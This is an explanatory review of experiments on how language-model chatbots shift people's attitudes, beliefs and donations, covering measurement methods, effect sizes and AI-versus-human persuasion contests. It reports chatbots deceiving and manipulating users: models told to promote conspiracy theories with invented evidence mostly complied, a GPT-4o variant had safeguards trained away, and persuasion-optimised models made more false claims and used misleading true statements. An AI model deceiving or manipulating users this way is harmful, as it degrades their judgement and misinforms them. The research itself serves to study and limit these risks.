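# How language models influence users' emotions and beliefs, and how to measure it

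## What influence means and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. It learns this in a first, very large round of training on written material. After this round it can continue a document but is poor at conversation. A later round, called post-training, shapes how the model behaves when someone talks to it. For example, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, turned several freely available models into chatbots by training each on 100,000 example conversations. The company that runs a chatbot usually also gives the model instructions in a system prompt, a text that precedes every conversation and that users normally never see. These instructions can tell the same model to help a bank's customers or to argue against a carbon tax.

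A program can affect users without understanding them or wanting anything. An early example is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and released in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by searching the user's sentence for a pattern, substituting a few words and returning the result. Many early users were reportedly convinced that it understood them, even though they had heard explanations of its limits. The tendency to attribute a mind to a simple program is now called the "ELIZA effect".

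Today's far more capable chatbots can also influence people without anyone intending it. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, chatbots shifted people's opinions even when nobody had instructed them to persuade. It therefore makes sense to define influence as any change in a user's beliefs, attitudes, emotions or behaviour that a chatbot causes, intended or not.

### What can change

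A user who discusses nuclear disarmament with a chatbot may come away with a new belief, such as that a certain treaty has lapsed. This is a claim about the world, so it can be true or false. Her attitude, meaning how far she favours or opposes disarmament, may also change. Researchers usually ask her to place it on a scale from 0 to 100. She may feel frightened, or calmer than before. She may also say that she intends to sign a petition, and may or may not then sign it.

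Research papers tend to call all of this "persuasion". *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven studies that between them measured attitude change, intentions, compliance, support for a policy and "perceived message effectiveness". The last of these measures how convincing a message seems to readers, not whether it influences them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) criticises OpenAI's risk assessment of the o1 model for relying mainly on raters' impressions of persuasiveness, which earlier research had found to correlate only rarely with actual persuasiveness. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), participants rated each conversation's persuasiveness from 1 to 7, reported their attitude before and after, and filled in separate questionnaires about their emotions. But the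 persuasiveness rating is the primary outcome, so the main result concerns how persuasive the chatbot felt to participants.

A chatbot's effect on attitudes may not predict its effect on behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both in 14,779 British adults. They counted a petition as signed only if the participant went to a separate website, typed in a name and email address, agreed to receive updates and clicked the button. They found no sign that the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in a second study. With only 15 and eight data points, a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected.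 But the same experiments suggest a reason to expect a gap. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did, whom a study measuring only attitudes would miss almost entirely.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is influence through reasons or appeals that a person can inspect and reject, while manipulation works by deceiving a person or bypassing their judgement. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) makes nearly the same distinction, but its term "persuasion" covers any influence that a person could in theory resist, including both rational persuasion and manipulation. Coercion and exploitation fall outside it. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) uses the narrower everyday sense,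 in which persuasion and manipulation are opposites, which is also the sense used here.

The 2024 definitions apply to a chatbot's outputs, not its motives. An output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what users believe, prefer or do by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. An output is manipulative if it is likely to have the same kind of effect by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Philosophers often add that manipulation must be intentional and covert. The 2024 definition requires neither, so researchers don't have to establish what a program intends. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) brings back the problem of intent by describing manipulation as "deliberately"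 circumventing a person's capacity to reason, yet it measures manipulation by counting phrases in transcripts.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". They give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Appeals to emotion are also hard to classify. Someone deciding whether to have a lump examined has good reason to be somewhat afraid, and a chatbot that mentions cancer may be giving relevant information or exploiting that fear, depending on proportion and context. Selective truth is even harder to classify, because when every fact in a conversation is accurate but favours one side, the user can check those facts but not the ones left out.

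A transcript can show that a chatbot attempted manipulation, and a before-and-after scale can show influence, but it takes a further experiment to show that the manipulation caused the influence. Akbulut and colleagues had a second language model search transcripts for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. Separately, they recorded whether participants changed their beliefs or acted differently. They call this second measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because a conversation may contain both honest arguments and manipulative cues, and either could cause a shift. More cues did not reliably go with more belief change, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less movement towards the chatbot's position.

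### Isolating the chatbot's effect

People change their minds for many reasons, such as the morning's news or second thoughts about what a question meant. To separate a chatbot's influence from these other causes, researchers randomly assign people either to talk to the persuasive chatbot or to join a control group, which does not get the treatment under test. On average, the groups then resemble each other in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, including those the researchers did not measure. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that any difference in answers afterwards therefore reflects the difference in treatment plus some random noise.

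Most studies ask for the attitude twice, before and after the conversation, mainly to make the estimate more precise. In the control group of *The AI's Poker Face*, first and second opinions correlated at 0.94, so people's starting points accounted for about 88% of the variation in their final answers. Adjusting for the starting point removes most of that variation, which makes a small shift easier to detect. However, the first answer may anchor the second, or the first question may reveal the study's purpose. Methodologists now widely recommend asking twice anyway, although *repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, a critique of this advice, notes that it rests on only six experiments with convenience samples.

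Researchers measure persistence, or how much of the effect remains, by following up with participants some weeks later. Some participants drop out before then. Five weeks after their first experiment, Chen and colleagues got answers from 3,412 of 5,198 participants. If people the chatbot had annoyed were less likely to return, the randomly assigned groups would no longer be balanced, so careful researchers check who dropped out and from which group.

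Participants can also bias a comparison by trying to help the experimenter. In 1962 the psychologist Martin Orne described what researchers now call demand effects, in which people guess what the experimenter hopes to find and respond accordingly. A person who has just spent nine minutes with a chatbot that argued for one side, and is then asked to answer on the same scale again, can easily tell what the experimenter hopes to find.

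The evidence on demand effects, where participants change their answers to suit the researchers, is fairly reassuring. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) repeated five well-known designs with more than 12,000 respondents and told a random share of them what the study was about, sometimes including the hypothesis. The results did not change. Even paying people to answer as the researchers expected had no consistent effect. The review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) also concludes that demand effects probably do limited damage and that good design normally deals with them.

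This does not automatically carry over to chatbots. Part of Mummolo and Peterson's explanation is that an online survey hides its purpose well and has no live experimenter who might drop hints, whereas a persuasive chatbot states its case openly and answers back. However, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that telling participants about a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion. If participants had been trying to please the researcher, this should have moved them further, although they might resist the chatbot and still want to oblige the researcher. Where doubt remains, a study can measure behaviour that requires participants to give something up, or use the technique that de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth proposed in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2017). The researcher deliberately induces the wish to please,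 measures how far it moves the answers, and uses that to put bounds on the result.

### Compared with what?

An effect is always a difference from something, and studies of chatbots differ a good deal in what that something is.

If the control group has no conversation, the measured effect reflects everything about the chat, including the arguments, ten minutes of thinking about the subject, and the pleasure or irritation of the exchange. If the control group chats with the AI about something unrelated, the comparison removes the effect of talking to an AI in general and leaves the effect of the content. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which tests models in their default configuration, has its control group talk about travel. It instructs the chatbot to discuss nothing else, because participants who have just answered policy questions might bring up policy and accidentally receive the treatment.

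Static text is a stricter control because it also presents arguments. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, control participants turned over information cards that favoured one side, as the chatbot did. The cards worked unusually well in the health experiments, which may explain why the chatbot's advantage over them was small there. A null result against such a control means that the chatbot did no better than slanted text, but it may still have influenced people.

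Comparing AI with a human shows whether the technology adds anything to what campaigners could already do. One experiment can include both this comparison and one with an unrelated control. Chen and colleagues measured support for immigrants' access to college on a five-point index. Compared with an unrelated video, their chatbot had an effect of 0.363 points, and a filmed appeal by a teacher had an effect of 0.349 points. It would therefore be accurate to report either a clear effect of AI or no detectable difference between AI and a human.

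### Effect sizes

In a hypothetical experiment, one group talks to a chatbot and a control group does not. Average support for a policy, on a 0–100 scale, is 40 in both groups beforehand. Afterwards it is 50 in the chatbot group and 41 in the control group.

Effect = (50 − 40) − (41 − 40) = 9 points

The control group's one point is what would have happened anyway, so it comes off. To compare this with a study that used a different scale, researchers divide by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers are spread. With an SD of 25:

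9 ÷ 25 = 0.36 SD

If 40% of the effect persists after a month, what is left is:

9 × 0.40 = 3.6 points, or about 0.14 SD

The SD should describe how much people differ from one another. If a paper instead divides by the SD of individual changes, which might be only 10, the same nine points become 0.9 SD and the effect looks much larger. Percentages can also make a small difference look large. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2025 that conversation with one model was 41% more persuasive than a static message, but the difference was 2.94 points on the scale. Averages don't show who changed, so an average shift of nine points could mean that everyone shifted by about nine points, or that roughly one person in six shifted by 50 points and the rest didn't change.

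### From one conversation to a population

An effect per person becomes an effect on society only through a product:

people reached × share who engage × effect per contact × persistence

If any one of these is close to zero, so is the result. Chen and colleagues show how this works with real figures, building on an older idea in political science that a voter must first receive a message before accepting it. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk with a political chatbot. Of 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 exchanged at least two messages with it, or 0.9%. In the survey experiment, support had risen by about 13 percentage points at once and by about 5 at the follow-up, so a little under 40% of the effect persisted. For 130 million American adults, about half of the total, the product comes to:

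130,000,000 × 0.0088 × 0.13 × 0.38 ≈ 57,000 people

Chen and colleagues call these people "votes", but the survey was about college tuition for immigrants, and nobody observed a vote. They also assume that the chatbot would work as well outside the survey as in it. The median expert they consulted expected video advertisements to have only 14% of their survey effect in the real world. If the same were true of the chatbot, the estimate would fall from 57,000 to about 8,000. The terms they multiply also aren't independent. Paid survey participants seemed more persuadable, or at least more willing to engage, than the people who came through the advertisements, so multiplying one group's effect by the other group's engagement probably overstates the total.

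For this reason, Simon considers attention the hard part, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggested in 2026 that it may also be the main bottleneck for changing behaviour. This applies to a campaigner who has to draw strangers into a conversation, but much less to a chatbot that people already open every day. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users across six leading chatbots in March 2025. If one in 2,000 of those users lastingly changed their mind, all in the same direction, the total would exceed the 57,000 in the advertising scenario.

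## Experiments in which a chatbot argues a case

The effect per contact is the easiest of those terms to measure. Research groups have collected roughly 100,000 conversations in which a chatbot argued for one side, and few researchers still doubt that chatbots can shift attitudes this way. They disagree more about how chatbots persuade people and whether they do it better than a skilled human.

The largest experiment appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues had British adults discuss one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models, for two to ten exchanges. The average version of the chatbot moved people 9.4 points on the 0–100 scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

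Press accounts put the sample at either about 42,000 or about 77,000 people. The paper's figure is 76,977, the sum of 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants in three successive studies. This sum double-counts anyone who took part in more than one study, so the lower figure is probably the number of different people.

### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

A company's newest model is usually larger than its predecessor and has also had different post-training, so comparing them can't separate the effects of size and post-training. To isolate the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same conversational post-training to freely available models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Persuasion rose by 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used in the first round of training.

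Among commercial models, which developers post-train in different and undisclosed ways, the corresponding figure was 0.32 points, with an uncertainty interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, both of which are probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.50 points, more than the 3.19 points that the overall trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Since the two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, post-training is the likely cause, but without knowing OpenAI's methods, outsiders can't tell which change mattered.

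The researchers then tried two methods of making the models more persuasive. The simpler one trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study, which added 0.26 points, an effect indistinguishable from zero. The other used a reward model, a second program trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the user. At each turn the chatbot generated at least 12 candidate replies, and the user saw the one with the highest score. This added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3 among the freely available models.

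Hackenburg and colleagues reported in their preprint that the smallest model to receive this treatment, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model this size can run on a laptop, where its developer can't monitor it or switch it off. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points from the reward model, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

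Instructions made about as much difference. The researchers randomly gave each chatbot one of eight instructions, the plainest of which told it to be as persuasive as it could. Chatbots with that instruction moved people by 8.34 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners, did worse than the plain instruction. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. In deep canvassing, the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging.

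Personal data made much less difference than public debate about "microtargeting" would suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some chatbots the participant's initial rating and the reasons for it, and trained others using details such as age, gender and party as well. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

Earlier studies disagreed on whether personalization makes a language model more persuasive. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* found that GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent in debates, and clearly more persuasive once it had a little personal information, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). The meta-analysis lists this study with 300 participants per comparison. By contrast, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and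 colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

The *Science* estimate deserves more weight because its sample was much larger. But it measures only the value of giving the chatbot information about the user in advance, since the "unpersonalised" versions could also adapt to what the user said during the conversation.

### More facts, less accuracy

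The advantage of the fact-heavy instruction led the researchers to examine information density, the number of checkable factual claims a chatbot makes in a conversation. They counted these claims with GPT-4o, whose counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Across all the experimental conditions, density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, and 75% among commercial models.

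The pattern also appeared when the researchers had not asked for facts. The reward model was trained only to predict attitude change, but using it to select replies added about one claim per conversation for the freely available models. For commercial models, it added fewer claims and increased persuasion by less.

This is good evidence, but not proof, that people were persuaded by the facts. The researchers randomly assigned instructions rather than the number of claims, and telling a chatbot to cite evidence may also make its replies longer, more confident or more specific. The correlation across the eight instructions was 0.77, with a wide interval of 0.09 to 0.99.

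Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of human fact-checkers. The researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81% did. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5's share also fell, from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the older one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

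To test whether falsehoods persuade better than facts, the researchers told one large model to make information up. The share of its claims that were inaccurate rose by only 2.5 percentage points, and the model became, if anything, slightly less persuasive. Such a small increase makes this a weak test, but a broader analysis that adjusted for the total number of claims also found no sign that inaccurate claims made a conversation more persuasive. David Rand of MIT, a co-author, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A plausible explanation for the inaccurate claims is that a model that has to keep producing claims runs short of true ones.

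The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. In the average condition, the chatbot made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Users of the optimised chatbot would therefore hear almost seven false or mostly false claims per conversation, compared with about one.

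### Arguing for a candidate

Candidate preference should be harder to shift than opinion on a particular planning rule or tax, because most people have thought more about whom to vote for. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether a chatbot could shift it during the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk for three to five rounds with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. They ran another experiment in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics.

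Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* that a conversation of about six minutes produced a shift of nearly four points in the US experiment. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were around ten points among voters who had favoured the other side. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the chatbots were more effective with a candidate's opponents than with its existing supporters when arguing for that candidate. Even the US effect was larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements.

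The most likely reason for the smaller American effect is that voters already knew so much about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Earlier research on persuasion between humans, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite, found that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about. The large effect in Massachusetts fits this explanation, since few voters probably had firm opinions on psychedelics. However, the comparison between countries was not randomised, and the elections differed in many other ways, including how polarised the electorates were.

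The chatbots again persuaded people mainly with facts. When Lin and colleagues instructed the model not to use facts, it became much less persuasive. This evidence is experimental, unlike the correlations in the *Science* study, but a chatbot that isn't allowed to cite facts also has to converse quite differently, so the lack of facts may not explain the whole drop. Arguments about policy were more persuasive than arguments about the candidates' personalities.

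The chatbots were told to be truthful, but in all three countries those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. In the accompanying commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that this reflects imbalances in what the models "know". So voters on one side could receive worse information even if the operator intended to treat both sides alike.

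### AI against human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. It pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants and estimated an advantage for AI of 0.02 SD, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

The studies behind that average differ greatly, and the average partly reflects older models. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven tested a single written message, so the chatbot couldn't answer objections. Two of the five interactive comparisons came from Chen and colleagues, who used a film as the human appeal. The pooled studies therefore provide very little evidence comparing AI and humans in the same kind of political conversation. When the researchers adjusted for language model, format and subject together,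 interactive designs favoured AI much more than single messages did, but they acknowledge that 12 data points are too few to support this analysis well.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison so far between human and AI persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants chatted by text without knowing whether their partner was a human or a model. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all newer than any in the meta-analysis. In the attitude experiments, the researchers told every model to provide information, because that instruction had worked best in the *Science* study. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

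The researchers gave their human persuaders unusually good conditions. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions that all the persuaders would argue for. The best performers in each group could win up to £1,000.

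| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Positions received 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
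| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

These leads are far larger than the average in the meta-analysis. If answers had an SD of 25 points, as in the earlier worked example, the lead over random workers would be about 0.33 SD. The highest estimate for any individual human, one of the coached debaters, was 9.9 points, which is 4 points below the AI average. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

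In the coaching study, debaters received a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it, read its instructions, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what it would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only one point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so they may not have improved. They trailed the AI by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 points after it, compared each time with the AI in the same study.

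### Does AI win only by writing more?

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. One could object that the experiment measured typing speed rather than persuasive skill.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by delaying each of the AI's replies by about 92 seconds and adjusting its target length every day until its average approached the debaters'. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations with the slowed AI had about as many turns as before, so the loss did not come from people leaving sooner.

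Slowing the AI also reduced its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, while their ratings of warmth and enjoyment fell about half as far. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People also seemed poor at noticing errors, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt that their partner had lied.

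However, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The coached debaters' 54% increase amounted to only 1.6 claims, which implies that they ended with fewer than five per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but only tied with them, so the debaters may have been more persuasive per claim. In an analysis that includes the slowed AI, humans also came out 1.4 points ahead for an equal number of claims, although the interval just includes zero.

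Additional claims probably also have diminishing returns. When slowed down, the AI made 25 fewer claims and its effect fell by about four points, or roughly 0.17 points per claim. This is little more than half the rate in the *Science* study, but the comparison is only approximate because the two studies used different models and counting methods.

The objection is largely right about how the AI wins, but the advantage is still real because a campaign using a chatbot has no reason to slow it down. Even when slowed down, the AI matched champion debaters who had prepared for weeks, and most campaigns don't have volunteers that good.

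The mechanism limits where the result should apply. These experiments tested only text, and a chatbot that speaks would lose much of its advantage in speed, because reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply, so real canvassers with prepared passages might close part of the gap.

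### From opinions to donations

The petition experiments suggested that being better at changing attitudes may not mean being better at changing behaviour, so Hackenburg and colleagues ran a separate contest over donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

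Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give something, by 6 percentage points, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts. The estimate for the canvassers is uncertain (interval 1.5 to 11.6 pence), partly because the control group had only 341 people. The headline ratio of three to one is therefore less certain than the AI's lead of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1).

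The AI won this contest after the researchers told it to explain what individual donations achieve, an approach that had worked well in the petition experiments, instead of giving it the instructions it had used for politics. The result therefore shows that AI can beat professionals at getting a small donation if its operator picks a suitable approach, but not that a chatbot that is good at changing opinions will also change behaviour. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is also much easier than setting up a monthly payment from one's own account.

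### What remains after a month, and after ten

Most, but not all, of the immediate effect fades. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the election experiments, roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked everyone from the human-against-AI contests to answer again. For the attitude experiments, this was a median of ten months later, whereas an earlier experiment on conspiracy beliefs had followed people for two months. Of the 4,055 participants in the attitude experiments, 2,782 responded. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.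 Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

These figures come from different models, questions and participants, so they don't form a single curve, but they suggest that one conversation still has a small effect after most of a year. An effect of two points is also evidence against the idea that participants were simply trying to please the researchers, since few would remember months later which answer was expected. Nobody has established whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up, or whether each conversation would only renew an effect that keeps fading.

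### Would people read this without payment?

Almost all these participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to complete studies. This is the obvious weakness of the evidence, because people who are paid to take part give the chatbot attention that others may not. Of the people who saw Chen and colleagues' advertisement, fewer than one in a hundred went on to talk to the chatbot.

Participants in the *Science* study could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes, so payment alone does not explain how long they stayed. Between 1.7% and 3.5% dropped out after being assigned to a condition. Dropout differed somewhat between conditions, but the main results stayed the same when the researchers assumed that everyone who left had not changed their mind.

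Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Disclosure of this kind reduced persuasion in the transparency experiment described earlier, so a chatbot that did not disclose its purpose might have had a larger effect on the same people.

The objection applies most to using these numbers to predict effects in a population. It applies less to the comparison between AI and humans, because both faced the same paid audience. The AI led in 45 of 49 subgroups and among people taking part for the first time.

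But even this comparison depends on attention, because the AI's advantage came from making more claims. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation, against about 350 for the slowed version. Someone reading at home on a phone may skim those 1,900 words or close the window, and then the extra claims have no effect. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. A message from a trusted friend or doctor might do better than any of the human efforts measured here, and so might a chatbot that someone has consulted every day for a year.

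## Experiments with misleading, slanted and sponsored answers

In most experiments on political persuasion, the chatbot openly argues for a position that many reasonable people hold, and most of its factual claims are accurate. But a company or campaign could instruct a chatbot to argue for something false, or to favour one side while appearing to give neutral help. If people recognise poor evidence, it should be harder to persuade them of something false, and if they resist steering they know about, it should work only while hidden. The evidence so far gives only limited support to either idea.

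In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that argued against it, and their belief in the theory fell. One explanation is that people respond to good evidence, in which case a chatbot arguing for a conspiracy theory should be much less persuasive. Another is that people respond to anything that looks like evidence, in which case a chatbot should be about equally persuasive on either side.

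### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared these explanations in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each one to a chatbot instructed either to debunk the theory or to promote it. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

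The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed through further training. Debunking a conspiracy theory lowered belief in it by 12.1 points, and promoting it raised belief by 13.6. The two effects differed in size by 1.5 points (interval −1.0 to 4.0), so neither side had a clear advantage. Ordinary GPT-4o gave similar results in the second experiment, where debunking lowered belief by 12.9 points and promotion raised it by 11.9. Its safeguards made little difference because it argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to.

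The paper also reports these effects as more than one standard deviation, which makes them look very large, but the ratings had an SD of only about 11 points because the researchers had excluded everyone with a firm opinion. With an SD of 25, as in the earlier worked example, 13.6 points would be about 0.54 SD.

None of the experiments had a control group without a persuasive conversation. The researchers relied on earlier studies in which people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated hardly changed their belief. The main finding, a gap of about 25 points between the two groups, can still be attributed to the conversations because participants were randomly assigned. The missing control group matters more when comparing the effects of debunking and promotion. If thinking about a conspiracy theory for five minutes lowered belief by two points, the figures would overstate the effect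 of debunking by two points and understate the effect of promotion by the same amount.

Debunking was better than promotion at producing large changes in belief, although the averages don't show this. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% in the promotion group. Debunking led some people to largely abandon a theory, though promotion persuaded a larger number that one might have some truth to it.

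Participants did not seem to notice the poorer evidence. In the first two experiments, they rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger and said it gave them more new information. They also considered it no more biased than the debunking chatbot. This may be partly because participants had chosen a theory they found somewhat credible, so the promoting chatbot agreed with them and the debunking one contradicted them.

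### Telling the chatbot to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whether it was promoting or debunking a conspiracy theory. The share of false claims made in support of conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but promotion now raised it by only 4.6 points.

Two separate changes produced this drop. In about 15% of the conversations in the promotion group, the chatbot did not promote the theory and often argued against it, which lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. In the other 85%, it promoted the theory with about 64% of the effect that ordinary GPT-4o had, or roughly 7.6 points. The average across both kinds of conversation is:

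(0.85 × 7.6) − (0.15 × 14.4) ≈ 4.3 points

This is close to the measured 4.6 points. If the chatbot had promoted the theory every time, the effect would still have fallen from 11.9 points to about 7.6. More than half of the drop therefore seems to come from weaker arguments, although Costello and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to conversations in which the chatbot changed sides.

The researchers did not preregister the third experiment, and they compared it with experiments whose participants were recruited separately and were about 11 years older on average. But age did not predict how much people's beliefs changed, and the debunking effect stayed the same, so the instruction is still the most likely cause.

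Even in the quarter of promotional conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. A chatbot can truthfully say that governments have run secret experiments on their own citizens, but omit that nothing connects those experiments to the trails behind aircraft. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering", which means using true statements to create a false impression.

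The fourth experiment tested newer models with their ordinary safeguards and gave them permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims when told to promote | Change in belief when told to promote (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

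GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to promote it, and refused outright in another 15.6%. Developers can therefore build a capable model that mostly won't promote conspiracy theories, but three of the four leading models at the time would. The persuasiveness of those three did not depend on how often their claims were false. Claude's claims were false less than half as often as Gemini's, yet it changed people's beliefs at least as much. This fits the earlier finding that false claims are no more persuasive than true ones, but it also means that making false claims reduced a model's persuasiveness little or not at all.

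### Correction and sharing

Every participant in the promotion groups received a correction before leaving. They first read that the AI might have used fabricated information and confirmed that they understood this. GPT-4o then rebutted each false claim from the previous conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Among participants who had talked with ordinary GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below where it had started.

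These new beliefs were evidently not hard to correct. But the correction came within minutes, and the correcting chatbot had the full transcript and the first chatbot's instructions. Someone misled by a chatbot outside an experiment would usually get no correction, let alone one that addressed every false claim.

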